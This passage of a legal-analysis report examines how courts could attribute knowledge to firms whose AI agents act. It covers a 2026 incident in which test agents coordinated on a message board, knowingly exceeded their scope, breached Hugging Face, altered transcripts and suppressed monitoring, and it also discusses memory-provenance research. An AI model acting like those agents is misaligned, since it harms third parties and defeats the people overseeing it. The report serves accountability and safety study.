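| Senior managers only | No, and a clerk's reading the alert would not have changed that |
| Collective knowledge | No, unless the court adds the agent's information to the employees' |
| Agent treated as an employee | Yes, once the reply reached the model |
| Diamantis's functional test | Probably, if similar firms send such alerts to someone who reads them |
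| Erickson's structural scienter | Not by itself, but the abandoned mailbox could help to prove scienter |
| Perrier's metric | Yes, because the agent ran a reliable check and the log is quick to search |

Even the approaches that attribute the agent's knowledge to the firm establish only that the firm knew the check had failed, not that it knew the account belonged to a thief. If three in four accounts that fail the check are legitimate and fail because of spelling differences, a failure is a reason to phone the merchant but falls well short of knowledge of fraud.

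The firm's position is worse if, on the afternoon before the payment, the accounts manager received a bulletin listing the thief's account number. The manager had the number and the agent was about to pay that account, so the firm had the information it needed, like the person holding the coins. Software could have compared the two numbers in a fraction of a second, which under Diamantis's test is a strong argument that the firm knew. Respondeat superior would attribute the manager's knowledge to the firm, but the manager knew only that the account was dangerous, not that the firm was about to use it.

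American commercial law has a useful compromise. Under section 1-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, information that an organisation receives counts from the time it would have reached the individual handling the transaction if the organisation had used due diligence. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on significant information and reasonably following them. An alert system that sends failed bank checks to an abandoned mailbox does not look like a reasonable routine. However, the rule assumes that a human is handling the transaction, and in this case the agent was handling it.

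This kind of rule seems right for deciding who should bear the $48,000 loss, but it would be a harsh basis for convicting the firm of a crime that requires actual knowledge. To convict, a prosecutor should have to find a person who knew, or who suspected and deliberately avoided finding out.

### Why did nobody read it?

An alert can go unread because of bad luck, cost-cutting or a cover-up. Diamantis illustrates this with a gas company whose lawyers know the safety rules and whose field staff know how they run the pipeline, but who never talk to each other. A technical fault that nobody could have detected may have blocked their messages. Executives may have decided that a better system cost too much. Or an executive may have cut off communication to protect the company from liability. The three cases are the same under respondeat superior, because no single employee knew both facts. The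 doctrine of wilful blindness may not apply even to the cover-up, since the executive kept other people ignorant.

To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs to know where the alert went, when it arrived, who could open that mailbox and whether anyone did. The alert's exact wording matters too, since "check completed with exceptions" is much easier to ignore than "the account name does not match". Delivery records show only that the alert arrived, and a record that someone opened it does not prove that they took it in, as the Intel employee's case showed.

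The investigator also needs the history of the alert settings. If the firm's IT department forgot to redirect the mailbox in June, the firm looks disorganised. If the accounts manager created a rule in September to delete failed-check alerts, the day after asking a colleague whether the new supplier was genuine, the firm looks much more culpable. The number of alerts helps explain less suspicious failures. One employee who receives 600 alerts a night cannot read them properly, and whoever set the staffing level may have known that.

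The investigator should also find out who had permission to search the log, what tools they had, how long a search took and what searches they had run before. If the accounts team searched the log every Friday for failed checks, that routine would have found this one within days. If only the developer could search it, the firm may have had no practical way to learn what was there, and the investigator would turn to what the developer saw. The same kinds of record are relevant to the warnings that OpenAI missed in the 2026 Hugging Face attack.

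A company's written policy is not enough to answer these questions. Elliott would look at how the company usually carries out its policies, by comparing what happened to the disputed alert with what happened to earlier ones.

### Do logs punish the companies that keep them?

If a log can prove what a company knew, its lawyers may advise it not to keep one. Erickson cites a model by the economist Steven Shavell in which people have a reason to avoid getting information if their liability depends on what they actually know. Diamantis sees the same problem with internal audits, which help a company prevent crimes but can also give it the knowledge that turns lawful conduct into a crime.

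The worry that companies will avoid knowledge to avoid liability is justified under respondeat superior, because a company that scatters its information is less likely to have one employee who knows enough to make it liable. The worry would also be justified if every line of a log counted as knowledge. A firm whose agents write a million lines a day would then be treated as knowing all of them, even though nobody could read them, and it would be safer keeping no log.

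Courts can reduce the problem by asking what a reasonable firm would have recorded and reviewed. The building firm would then gain nothing by deleting the "no match" reply or never saving it, since a reasonable firm would have saved it and sent it to someone who could stop the payment. Courts also would not automatically treat the firm as knowing about an obscure entry on line 700,000. Keeping the log could also help the firm, because if an intruder had altered the supplier database and the bank had returned a match, the log would be the firm's best evidence that it had no reason to suspect anything.

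## What did the records of the 2026 Hugging Face attack show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The company had given them tasks from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can attack software through a specified flaw, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone and offline, but some got onto the internet and began sharing ideas for cheating. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for information about how OpenAI would score the test.

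The agents wrote down their reasons before trying each way in, and few incidents have left so much evidence of what AI agents treated as true. Unlike the agents, OpenAI can be a defendant, but much less of the published evidence concerns what its staff knew.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the evidence at its offices for six days over three visits. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, including the raw chain of thought, and a copy of the improvised message board on which about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

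At first OpenAI gave the investigators only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection overrepresented agents that took part, so it could not show how many held back. On their third visit, the investigators received nearly 1,200 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in this set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it, because most had small pieces missing. Some agents had also tried to alter their own transcripts. The investigators found small, obvious alterations in about 7% of the transcripts but could not rule out subtler ones.

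Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators had an AI model do most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, so the reviewer may not have been independent. An unreleased research model powered nearly all the other agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding label. The first AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since other agents had approved the change.

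The investigators could not run the unreleased model themselves because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They therefore could not replay an episode with one fact changed to see whether the agent would still have attacked. OpenAI says it moved the model to restricted storage, so a court might still be able to order such a test.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. None was about what OpenAI's employees knew. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and the company's internal investigation.

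OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it limited the published report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators paraphrased other passages, but a court would want the original text. They took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They disclosed that they made some drafting decisions to avoid deterring other companies from outside investigations, but they stand by their conclusions.

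### Did the agents recognise that the attack was outside their task?

Many of the agents knew the attack was unauthorized, if their written reasoning accurately reflects what they believed. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway. One agent refused to take part because the activity looked malicious. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

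To save time, Wijk and colleagues had AI classifiers check only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents recognised the problem. The classifiers found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. If 10% of the agents had believed that, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about 4% of the time, and a sample of 10 would miss them about 35% of the time. The evidence supports the claim that agents often recognised the problem, but it can't establish what a particular agent believed without someone reading that agent's transcript.

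A scan of the full set found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried. One dismissed the idea as not its task, and another noted that there was no user to tell. The agents could respect limits in other situations. One proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data. Another, which had probably joined the attack, objected that this would be *social engineering* (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first dropped the plan.

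Under hacking law, acting "outside my task" is not quite the same as acting "without Hugging Face's permission". A clerk who wanders round a timber yard during working hours is neglecting the job but isn't trespassing if the yard is open to visitors. The agents' use of other people's login details is better evidence about permission, since they had little reason to think Hugging Face had agreed to it. Approval from other agents on the message board was no substitute for Hugging Face's permission.

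The agents believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each task, but OpenAI was not using such a grader. This mistake explains much of their behaviour, including their interest in altering the transcripts. It would not help a human defendant, because someone who is wrong about how a test is marked can still know that a building belongs to somebody else.

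The records also bear on FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's claim that supposedly rogue agents turn out to have been following instructions. OpenAI did instruct these agents to hack, but only to hack test software using a specified flaw, and it said they would fail if they used another method. An AI review of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 were interested in the scoring system and 25 had received an assignment from another agent or were dividing up work with others. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, but they suggest that some agents coordinated with each other, which Ferguson's comparison to a hammer does not account for.

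### What did OpenAI's staff know, and when?

The following sequence comes from the main public source, the technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August, the same day as the independent report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and instances of internet access that the rules did not allow |
| 27 June | After an automated alert, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
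| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an internal system had an administrator-level compromise, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests after making security fixes |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
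| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unexpected activity by its agents |
| 20 July | Staff connected that activity with the Hugging Face attack and told Hugging Face |

The message of 17 July suggests that its senders did not know OpenAI's own agents were responsible. Maxime Boonen's email to Quoine supported a similar inference. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. On this account, OpenAI did not have actual knowledge of the attack until a week after it ended. A claimant would still want the internal messages from that week, since the account is OpenAI's own.

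It is less clear what OpenAI knew about the danger beforehand. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that in early July the board's existence was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The responders' knowledge counts as the company's under *respondeat superior*, but probably not under a test based only on what senior people knew.

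Diamantis's example of the loose change also fits. One team saw agents get online in May, responders saw them exchanging messages in June, and responders found a compromised system in July. Someone who put these facts together would have had good reason to fear that the agents could cooperate to break into systems outside OpenAI. The published account does not establish whether anyone made that connection before the tests resumed.

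Even together, these facts do not amount to knowledge of an attack that had not yet happened. They are better evidence of recklessness, but that depends on what the on-call staff thought they were deciding on 27 June. If the staff thought the message board was odd but harmless, they were careless at most. The case that OpenAI was reckless would be much stronger if they wrote that the agents might attack another company but that stopping the run would be inconvenient.

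The case for wilful blindness looks weaker. In July, OpenAI took the compromised system offline, blocked the route the agents had used, and told the software's maker about the flaw. A company trying to avoid bad news would be unlikely to do that. The agents later got out through a different, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI does concede that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

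OpenAI uses a *reasoning monitor*, software that checks what agents write and do for signs of misconduct. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before the attack, OpenAI had monitored reasoning mainly in its internal coding agents rather than in research tests like these.

If the claim about the monitor is right, the evidence of danger was already in text that OpenAI's computers were processing, and software could have found it. That supports a finding that OpenAI should have known of the danger, but not that anybody did know. However, a monitor is easier to design after an attack than before it, and a claimant would need to know how often this one raises false alarms. American courts also generally do not let claimants use precautions a defendant took after an accident to prove negligence, although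 they may admit such evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes it.

### Fifteen attorneys general ask OpenAI to keep everything

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked the company to preserve all material relating to:

1. the intrusion, including other accounts and services the agents used;
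2. how OpenAI discovered it;
3. the unreleased model;
4. internal reviews and public statements about the intrusion;
5. cases in which models used login details exposed online;
6. past and current tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks;
7. earlier unauthorised access by OpenAI's models or agents;
8. notes that agents left for future versions of themselves, and OpenAI's response;
9. policies and oversight for keeping tests safe;
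10. concerns, complaints and recommendations about safeguards;
11. staff who were involved in any of this or knew about it.

The letter warned of sanctions for *spoliation*, the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. Its request is very broad, but it covers the company's knowledge much better than the independent investigation did. An engineer's complaint about the tests in June could reveal more about scienter than another thousand agent transcripts.

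The attorneys general also said, based on press reports, that OpenAI had been "on notice" of the risks. According to those reports, an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's controls, monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of test data. The claim about monitoring leaves out who disconnected the systems. If a manager did it to avoid reading the alerts, that would be strong evidence of wilful blindness. If the agents did it, the important question is when a human found out.

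Some evidence may already have been missing when the letter arrived. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that its switch to a fresh system on 6 July had erased the earlier message board, but it says it preserved the old system's storage. Lawyers should find out whether the May and June messages survive there, because they would help show what the responders could have read on 27 June.

Alabama, which had signed the letter, soon issued a subpoena, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

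### The LASST lawsuit

On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. LASST wants court orders against further hacking, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

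LASST can try to prove OpenAI's knowledge in two ways. The first is to attribute the agents' knowledge to the company. For this, LASST cites the independent investigators' finding that agents recognised the attack as "out of scope and unethical". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The second is to prove what people at the company knew. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Law360) reports an allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards.

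The warnings from May and June may be enough to show knowledge if OpenAI only had to know that it was running agents that sometimes got online. If it had to know that its agents were entering another company's computers without permission, the published records contain no proof that any employee knew before 20 July that this was happening to Hugging Face. LASST also invokes AB 316, which removes the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but removing that defence does not prove that a person acted knowingly.

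The court may never reach this question. LASST sued under California's unfair competition law, which requires it to show that it was itself injured, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the attack. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, acknowledged that Hugging Face is the obvious claimant, but Hugging Face had not sued. LASST has also asked for an order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing systems without authorisation through its agents. If OpenAI's agents attacked someone else without its staff knowing, the parties could have the same argument about knowledge again.

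### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiry

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state says OpenAI created a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and misled people about its safety. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

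This claim about knowledge is easier to support than LASST's because it concerns the safeguards rather than the attack. OpenAI acknowledges that it ran the tests with some safeguards off. Its best defense is that it needed to measure what the models could do and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. That defense was reasonable in April but weakened with each warning. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) also accuses OpenAI of lacking adequate monitoring, and the company's statement about its new reasoning monitor may help the state support that accusation.

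The deception claim requires comparing each public promise with what OpenAI knew at the time. The state cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That disclosure may help show why a court order is necessary, but it does not by itself prove what OpenAI knew in July.

California also complains that OpenAI redacted its answers to the subpoena. Redaction does less damage than deletion, because a judge can inspect the redacted passages and order the company to hand them over. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work with the attorney general's office.

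Bot Mutiny reports that the FTC has confirmed it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The investigation is broader than the Hugging Face attack. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr partly because the complaint had not alleged knowledge, so it may well look for evidence of what each company knew.

### Which claims can these records support?

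The attack illustrates law professor Paul Ohm's warning to senators that hacking laws are a poor fit for agents. The transcripts contain plenty of evidence that the agents meant to get in, but the published records do not identify anyone at OpenAI who wanted them to attack Hugging Face.

Gervais and Nay's approach might allow a court to close this gap by treating the agents' purpose as OpenAI's. OpenAI would reply that software is only an instrument. It could also invoke the adverse-interest exception, since the agents were cheating on OpenAI's test.

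| Claim | State of mind at issue | What the published records offer |
|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking charge | Intentional access without authorisation | Strong evidence about the agents, none that a person shared their aim |
| LASST's claim under section 502 | Knowing access without permission | Strong only if the agents' knowledge counts as OpenAI's, or if knowing about earlier misconduct is enough |
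| California's claim about safeguards | Knowledge that necessary safeguards were missing | OpenAI's admission that it turned some off, but little on whether staff trusted the isolation |
| A possible negligence claim by Hugging Face | What a reasonable company would have foreseen and done | Several warnings before the attack, and a decision to let a suspicious run continue |

The negligence claim has the most support, and it would depend least on the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face could make most of its case from the alerts, the decision to continue on 27 June and the approval to resume on 7 July. OpenAI could answer that it had made security fixes and that the agents later exploited an unknown flaw.

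To prove anything worse than negligence, a claimant would need records that OpenAI has not published. The most useful might be the on-call staff's notes from 27 June on why the run could continue, and whatever the person who approved the restart had read about the message board.

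## Can a belief be traced to its source?

The transcripts of the Hugging Face attack are good evidence of what many agents treated as true. Often, a court will also need to know where a belief came from. If the building firm's agent pays a supplier under a rule that a manager wrote, the manager has to defend the rule. If the agent picked up the rule from a website, whoever let it store website text as instructions has to defend that instead. A belief's *provenance* is the recorded chain from the belief back to its sources, including times and changes.

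### What to save for each source

| Source | What an investigator needs later |
|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions from the developer or deployer) | The full text in force at the time, its author and its earlier versions |
| User message | The exact words and attachments, the sender and the time |
| Retrieved document | The passage as the model received it, a copy of the whole document, its address and the time of retrieval |
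| Tool result | The request, the complete reply, the time and the tool's version |
| Stored memory | The note, its earlier wordings, the run that wrote it and the material that run was using |
| Another agent | The message, the sender's identity and the sender's own run record |
| Training | The exact model version and, from the developer, the training data and the order in which the model saw it |

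The building firm can save most of this itself, but only the developer has the training data, and another agent's run record may belong to another company.

The firm also needs the model's complete input at each step, because software often shortens long conversations. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a publicly reported incident in which an assistant deleted business emails after its software compressed the conversation and lost the instruction not to delete anything. Nobody had an objective way to tell what else the compression had removed.

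### A graph of the run

Saved items become much more useful when somebody records how they relate to each other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, represent a run as a *provenance graph*. Some of its nodes are pieces of content, such as a web page, a note or a payment amount. Others are events, such as a search or a tool call, each with an actor and a time. The links between nodes come in four families:

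- Procedural links record which event used or produced which content, and which version replaced which.
- Derivation links connect a text to the material it was made from, as a summary is made from a report.
- Causal links mean that a step would have been different, or would not have happened, without something else.
- Support links record whether one piece of content backs up, contradicts or invalidates another.

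Time stamps belong to the nodes, and one event coming before another is not enough to link the two. An agent can read a page at 10.02 and make a payment at 10.03 without the page having influenced the payment.

The links also differ in how far an investigator can trust them. The software that runs the agent can log most procedural links automatically. Causal links usually require an experiment to establish, and support links require someone's judgement. Wang and colleagues consider the weakest links to be those the agent declares, such as a citation in its answer.

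To trace a payment, an investigator works backwards from it. They find the tool call that made the payment, then the amount and account number in that call, then the content each value came from. They continue until they reach a person's instruction, an outside document or a gap in the record.

### A company policy that nobody wrote

Suppose a clerk at the building firm asks the agent how builders usually pay new suppliers. The agent finds a trade blog and saves a note about its contents. Ten weeks later, another clerk asks it to order $40,000 of slates from a new supplier. The agent finds the note, reports that "company policy is 50% in advance", and pays $20,000 to the supplier, which then disappears.

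| Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10.02 | Agent opens a web page | "Many builders pay new suppliers half in advance" |
| 3 March, 10.03 | Agent writes a summary | "A trade blog says paying half in advance is common" |
| 3 March, 10.04 | Agent saves a note | "New suppliers: pay 50% in advance" |
| 14 May, 9.15 | Agent retrieves the note | "New suppliers: pay 50% in advance" |
| 14 May, 9.16 | Agent calls the payment tool | $20,000 to the slate supplier |

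The investigator works backwards from the payment and finds that the agent calculated $20,000 from the price of the order and the note. The note has a date but no link to the summary or the blog. If the firm still has the run record for 3 March, the investigator can reconstruct the link by matching the times. If the firm deletes its logs after 30 days, the investigator is left with a note that looks like a house rule, and a court might conclude that the managers had adopted a risky policy when they had never heard of it.

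The blog may have been accurate, but the agent mistook its description of what other builders do for an instruction from this builder. Whether it was reasonable to rely on the note is a separate question, and answering it properly requires knowing about the blog.

### How often memory loses the source

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of failure. It uses 350 pairs of conversation histories built from airline, retail and telecoms tasks. In each pair, the same claim comes once from the user and once from a source that could not authorise the later action. One of the paper's seven categories covers outside procedures that become standing rules, as the blog's advice did.

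The study combined seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from widely used memory systems, with each of seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the system stored at least some claims as if they had more authority than their source gave them. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the systems kept 26% of these claims and gave too much authority to about two-thirds of those.

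Models given a note that had already lost its source took the forbidden action 50.3% of the time. The rate was lower, at 16.9%, when the system had to write and retrieve the note itself, because it often failed to save the claim. Attaching an authority label to each note reduced the rate to zero and left success on legitimate tasks almost unchanged, at about 40%. However, the benchmark treats every tool result as lacking authority, which makes labelling easier than it would be at a firm where some databases contain company policy.

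Another, simpler fix was to tell the system to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement. In a version of the test that required the system to keep the claim, this instruction cut the error rate from 55.8% to 9.9%.

Merging notes creates a similar problem. If the agent combines the blog's advice with a real company rule that managers must approve new suppliers, a single label reading "source: accounts manager" would be wrong about the blog's advice, which cost the firm $20,000.

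Missing sources also make errors harder to correct. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of persistent memory (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), cites work by Kwon in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but dropped its source performed worse than an empty memory.

### Designs that keep the link

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, propose a memory system in which every note carries a digital signature and a list of its "parents", the items that influenced it. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how strong the influence was. A trust score runs from 0 for trusted material to 3 for outside material, so higher numbers mean less trust. A new note takes the worst score among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold, *τ*:

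trust(note) = max { trust(parent) : weight(parent) > *τ* }

In the slate example, the blog page has a score of 3. If its weight is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.3, the summary also scores 3, and so does the note made from the summary if the link between them is strong enough. The system would then refuse to make a payment based on the note, but the agent could still use the note to answer questions about the building trade.

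One MemLineage test closely resembles this example. An agent summarised an outside vendor's document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. A system that used signatures alone trusted the summary because the agent had written it on the user's behalf, and sent a forbidden email. MemLineage kept a record that the summary came from the vendor's document and blocked the email.

Most of the results come from scripted agents, so they show that the rules work as designed but are weaker evidence of how real models behave. In a small live test with GPT-5.3-Codex, the unprotected agent took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials and the protected agent never did. With so few trials, the protected agent's true failure rate could still be as high as 16%.

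The design has a serious weakness when an agent rewrites its notes many times. In one scripted test, the first link had a weight of 0.9 and each later link was 0.7 times as strong as the one before. The fifth link's weight was 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. This was below the threshold of 0.3, so the system dropped the link and treated the note as trusted. It made the same error when the agent failed to list a parent. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on notes without parents, but it also blocks reminders that users saved themselves. An investigator should treat a note without parents as having an unknown origin.

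MemLineage stores a *hash* of the original source, a short code calculated from its contents. The hash can confirm that a saved copy of the blog matches the original, but it can't recreate the blog if nobody kept a copy. Writing a complete entry took about a fifth of a millisecond, so speed is not a good reason to leave out such records.

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) replaces plain-text notes with structured entries that record where a claim came from and whether the agent may treat it as fact. This improved results on two tests of long-term memory but requires extra computation whenever the agent saves something.

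### What current systems record

Researchers have worked much more on helping agents remember than on tracing their memories. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 153 with its provenance, 88 with auditing how an agent used that information, and only 27 with undoing the effects of a bad record. The work on provenance mostly consists of static logs, which do not show what else an agent derived from a given note.

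Commercial products have similar gaps. According to their public documentation, assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot let users view and delete saved memories, but Ding and colleagues found that such products rarely show what a memory was based on. They also cite an audit of 2,050 stored memories, 96% of which the system had created without the user's authorisation. A note in a firm's memory store is therefore poor evidence that anyone at the firm wrote or approved it.

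Wang and colleagues found that none of the memory systems they reviewed fully handled conflicting information or checked notes against evidence. None of the 25 benchmark entries in their catalogue tests the whole chain from source to action and recovery. Researchers have established ways to measure whether a citation supports a claim, but no agreed measure of how complete or accurate a provenance graph is. Completeness is hard to measure because the missing parts are not in the record, so a tester needs an artificial run with a full reference copy. Accuracy is hard to measure because careful people can draw different, equally defensible graphs of the same run. An expert witness who says that a tracing tool is "95% accurate" should therefore have to explain what it got right 95% of the time.

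### Present in the input, or the cause of the act?

A log can prove that a document was in the model's input, but not that the document changed what the agent did. Even without the note, the slate agent might have paid half in advance because the supplier asked it to.

One way to look for influence is to compare texts. LMLineage matches each sentence an agent writes with the most similar passage in each input document, and attributes whatever the match doesn't explain to the model's own knowledge. Hou and colleagues tested it on answers to ten Chinese-language web questions. It identified the right type of source (the user, the web or the model itself) for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on which model wrote them. For two of the three models, it recognised only 60% of the sentences that came from web pages.

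Even a perfect match would show only that two texts are similar, not that one led to the other. If the agent had read two blogs with the same advice, both would match the note equally well. A document can also affect an action without leaving any similar text, as when a warning makes an agent choose a smaller payment.

Tracing gets harder when the source is several steps back. *Tokengeist* (2026) follows a statement recursively through earlier turns of a conversation. In a test on corrected statements, combining this method with signals from inside the model raised the score for finding the original source from 0.13 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect. The combined method is still far too unreliable to decide a lawsuit on its own.

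The source an agent read may not be the original one. *LaunderBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a founding date "widely documented" because every page it found agrees. All the pages rely on one anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. A graph of the agent's run would show several sources unless someone also traced where the pages got their information.

### Running it again without the document

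The most direct way to test whether a document caused an action is to replay the run without it. Suppose the slate agent pays in advance in 18 of 20 replays with the note and in 3 of 20 without it. If the note never discourages payment, about 83% of the payments made with the note would not have happened without it, since (0.90 − 0.15) ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.83. This supports a finding that the note probably caused the payment, although 20 replays leave a wide margin of error. In general, the note is more likely than not to be the cause if it more than doubles the rate of payment.

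To test the blog's effect on the May run, the investigator would have to replay the March run without the blog, let the agent save whatever note it then wrote, and replay the May run with that note. Deleting the blog from the May run would change nothing, because the blog was not in that run.

Removing text also shortens the input, which might itself affect the model. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, a study of how outdated notes mislead agents. Their agent answered 90.7% of questions correctly with an outdated conclusion in its memory and 99.6% after they removed it. When they replaced the conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same form and length, accuracy was 99.1%, so almost all the harm came from the conclusion's content.

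Removing one document at a time can miss the cause. If the blog note and an email from the supplier would each have been enough to make the agent pay in advance, removing either one changes nothing, and the test wrongly rules out both. Courts face the same problem when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down. Chae and colleagues suggest looking for a group of sources sufficient on its own to produce the conclusion.

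They tested this idea in 50 simulated episodes in which an assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and drew conclusions from them. Another model recorded only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, its graph reached only about half of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact, but 95% to 100% of those that had become wrong. Random graphs with the same number of links reached about two-thirds. Such a graph is useful for repairing a memory store but risky as legal evidence. In the timber case, it would probably leave out the bank's "no match" reply because the reply did not support the payment. A court would need that reply to judge whether the payment was careless.

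A single replay proves little because the agent's output is partly random. Even when the operator turns down the randomness, small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can change the output. Repeating the run helps, but if the agent makes a mistake in one run out of 50, 20 replays will miss it about two-thirds of the time.

The original model may also be unavailable, as it was to the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Developers retire old versions and sometimes update a model without changing its name. A replay with a newer model shows how that model behaves, not necessarily how the original did.

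Web pages complicate a replay even if the firm saved everything its agent read. The blog may have changed since March, so the replay should use the saved copy. But once the investigator removes the blog, the agent may search for something else and open a page that nobody saved. The investigator then has to use today's version or make up a substitute, and each new page makes the replay less like the original run.

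Despite these limits, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies pay for the ability to replay runs before they pay for more detailed logs. A log can't record what would have happened if the agent had never seen the document.

### Beliefs that come from training

Some beliefs, such as the timber agent's guess about spelling, probably come from training rather than from anything in the run. Training processes an enormous amount of text and makes small adjustments to the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Very many documents contain the idea that names are often misspelled. Each may have changed the weights slightly, and removing any one document would probably have made no noticeable difference.

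A model's weights contain no record of which document caused which change. Ding and colleagues point out that nobody can look up, attribute or delete a fact in the weights as they could a database entry.

Investigators can search the training data for matching text if the developer gives them access. If a model repeats an unusual sentence word for word, and that sentence appears in only one document, the document is a plausible source. A search for a common opinion in ordinary words will return thousands of matches or no useful ones.

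Another method estimates a document's *influence*, meaning how much a particular answer would differ if the developer had left the document out of training. Retraining the model without the document would be the definitive test, but doing this for each document is far too expensive. Researchers therefore use mathematical approximations, which can help them identify documents worth examining but seldom prove that one of them caused an action. Ding and colleagues also cite research showing that the effect of removing training data can depend on the order of the training stages, so the records would need to include that order as well as a list of the documents.

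A simpler experiment is to give the same model version the failed name check without the note or the thief's email. If the model still attributes the failure to spelling, training was enough to produce that belief, although the experiment won't identify any particular training document as the source. If the belief is about a particular company, the investigator can also replace the company's name with an invented one. Chae and colleagues used nonsense names in their simulations so that the models could not rely on what they had learned in training.

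A belief with no source in the log does not necessarily come from training. LMLineage attributes text it cannot trace to the model's own knowledge, but the source may be a document that is missing from the log or that was poorly matched to the text.

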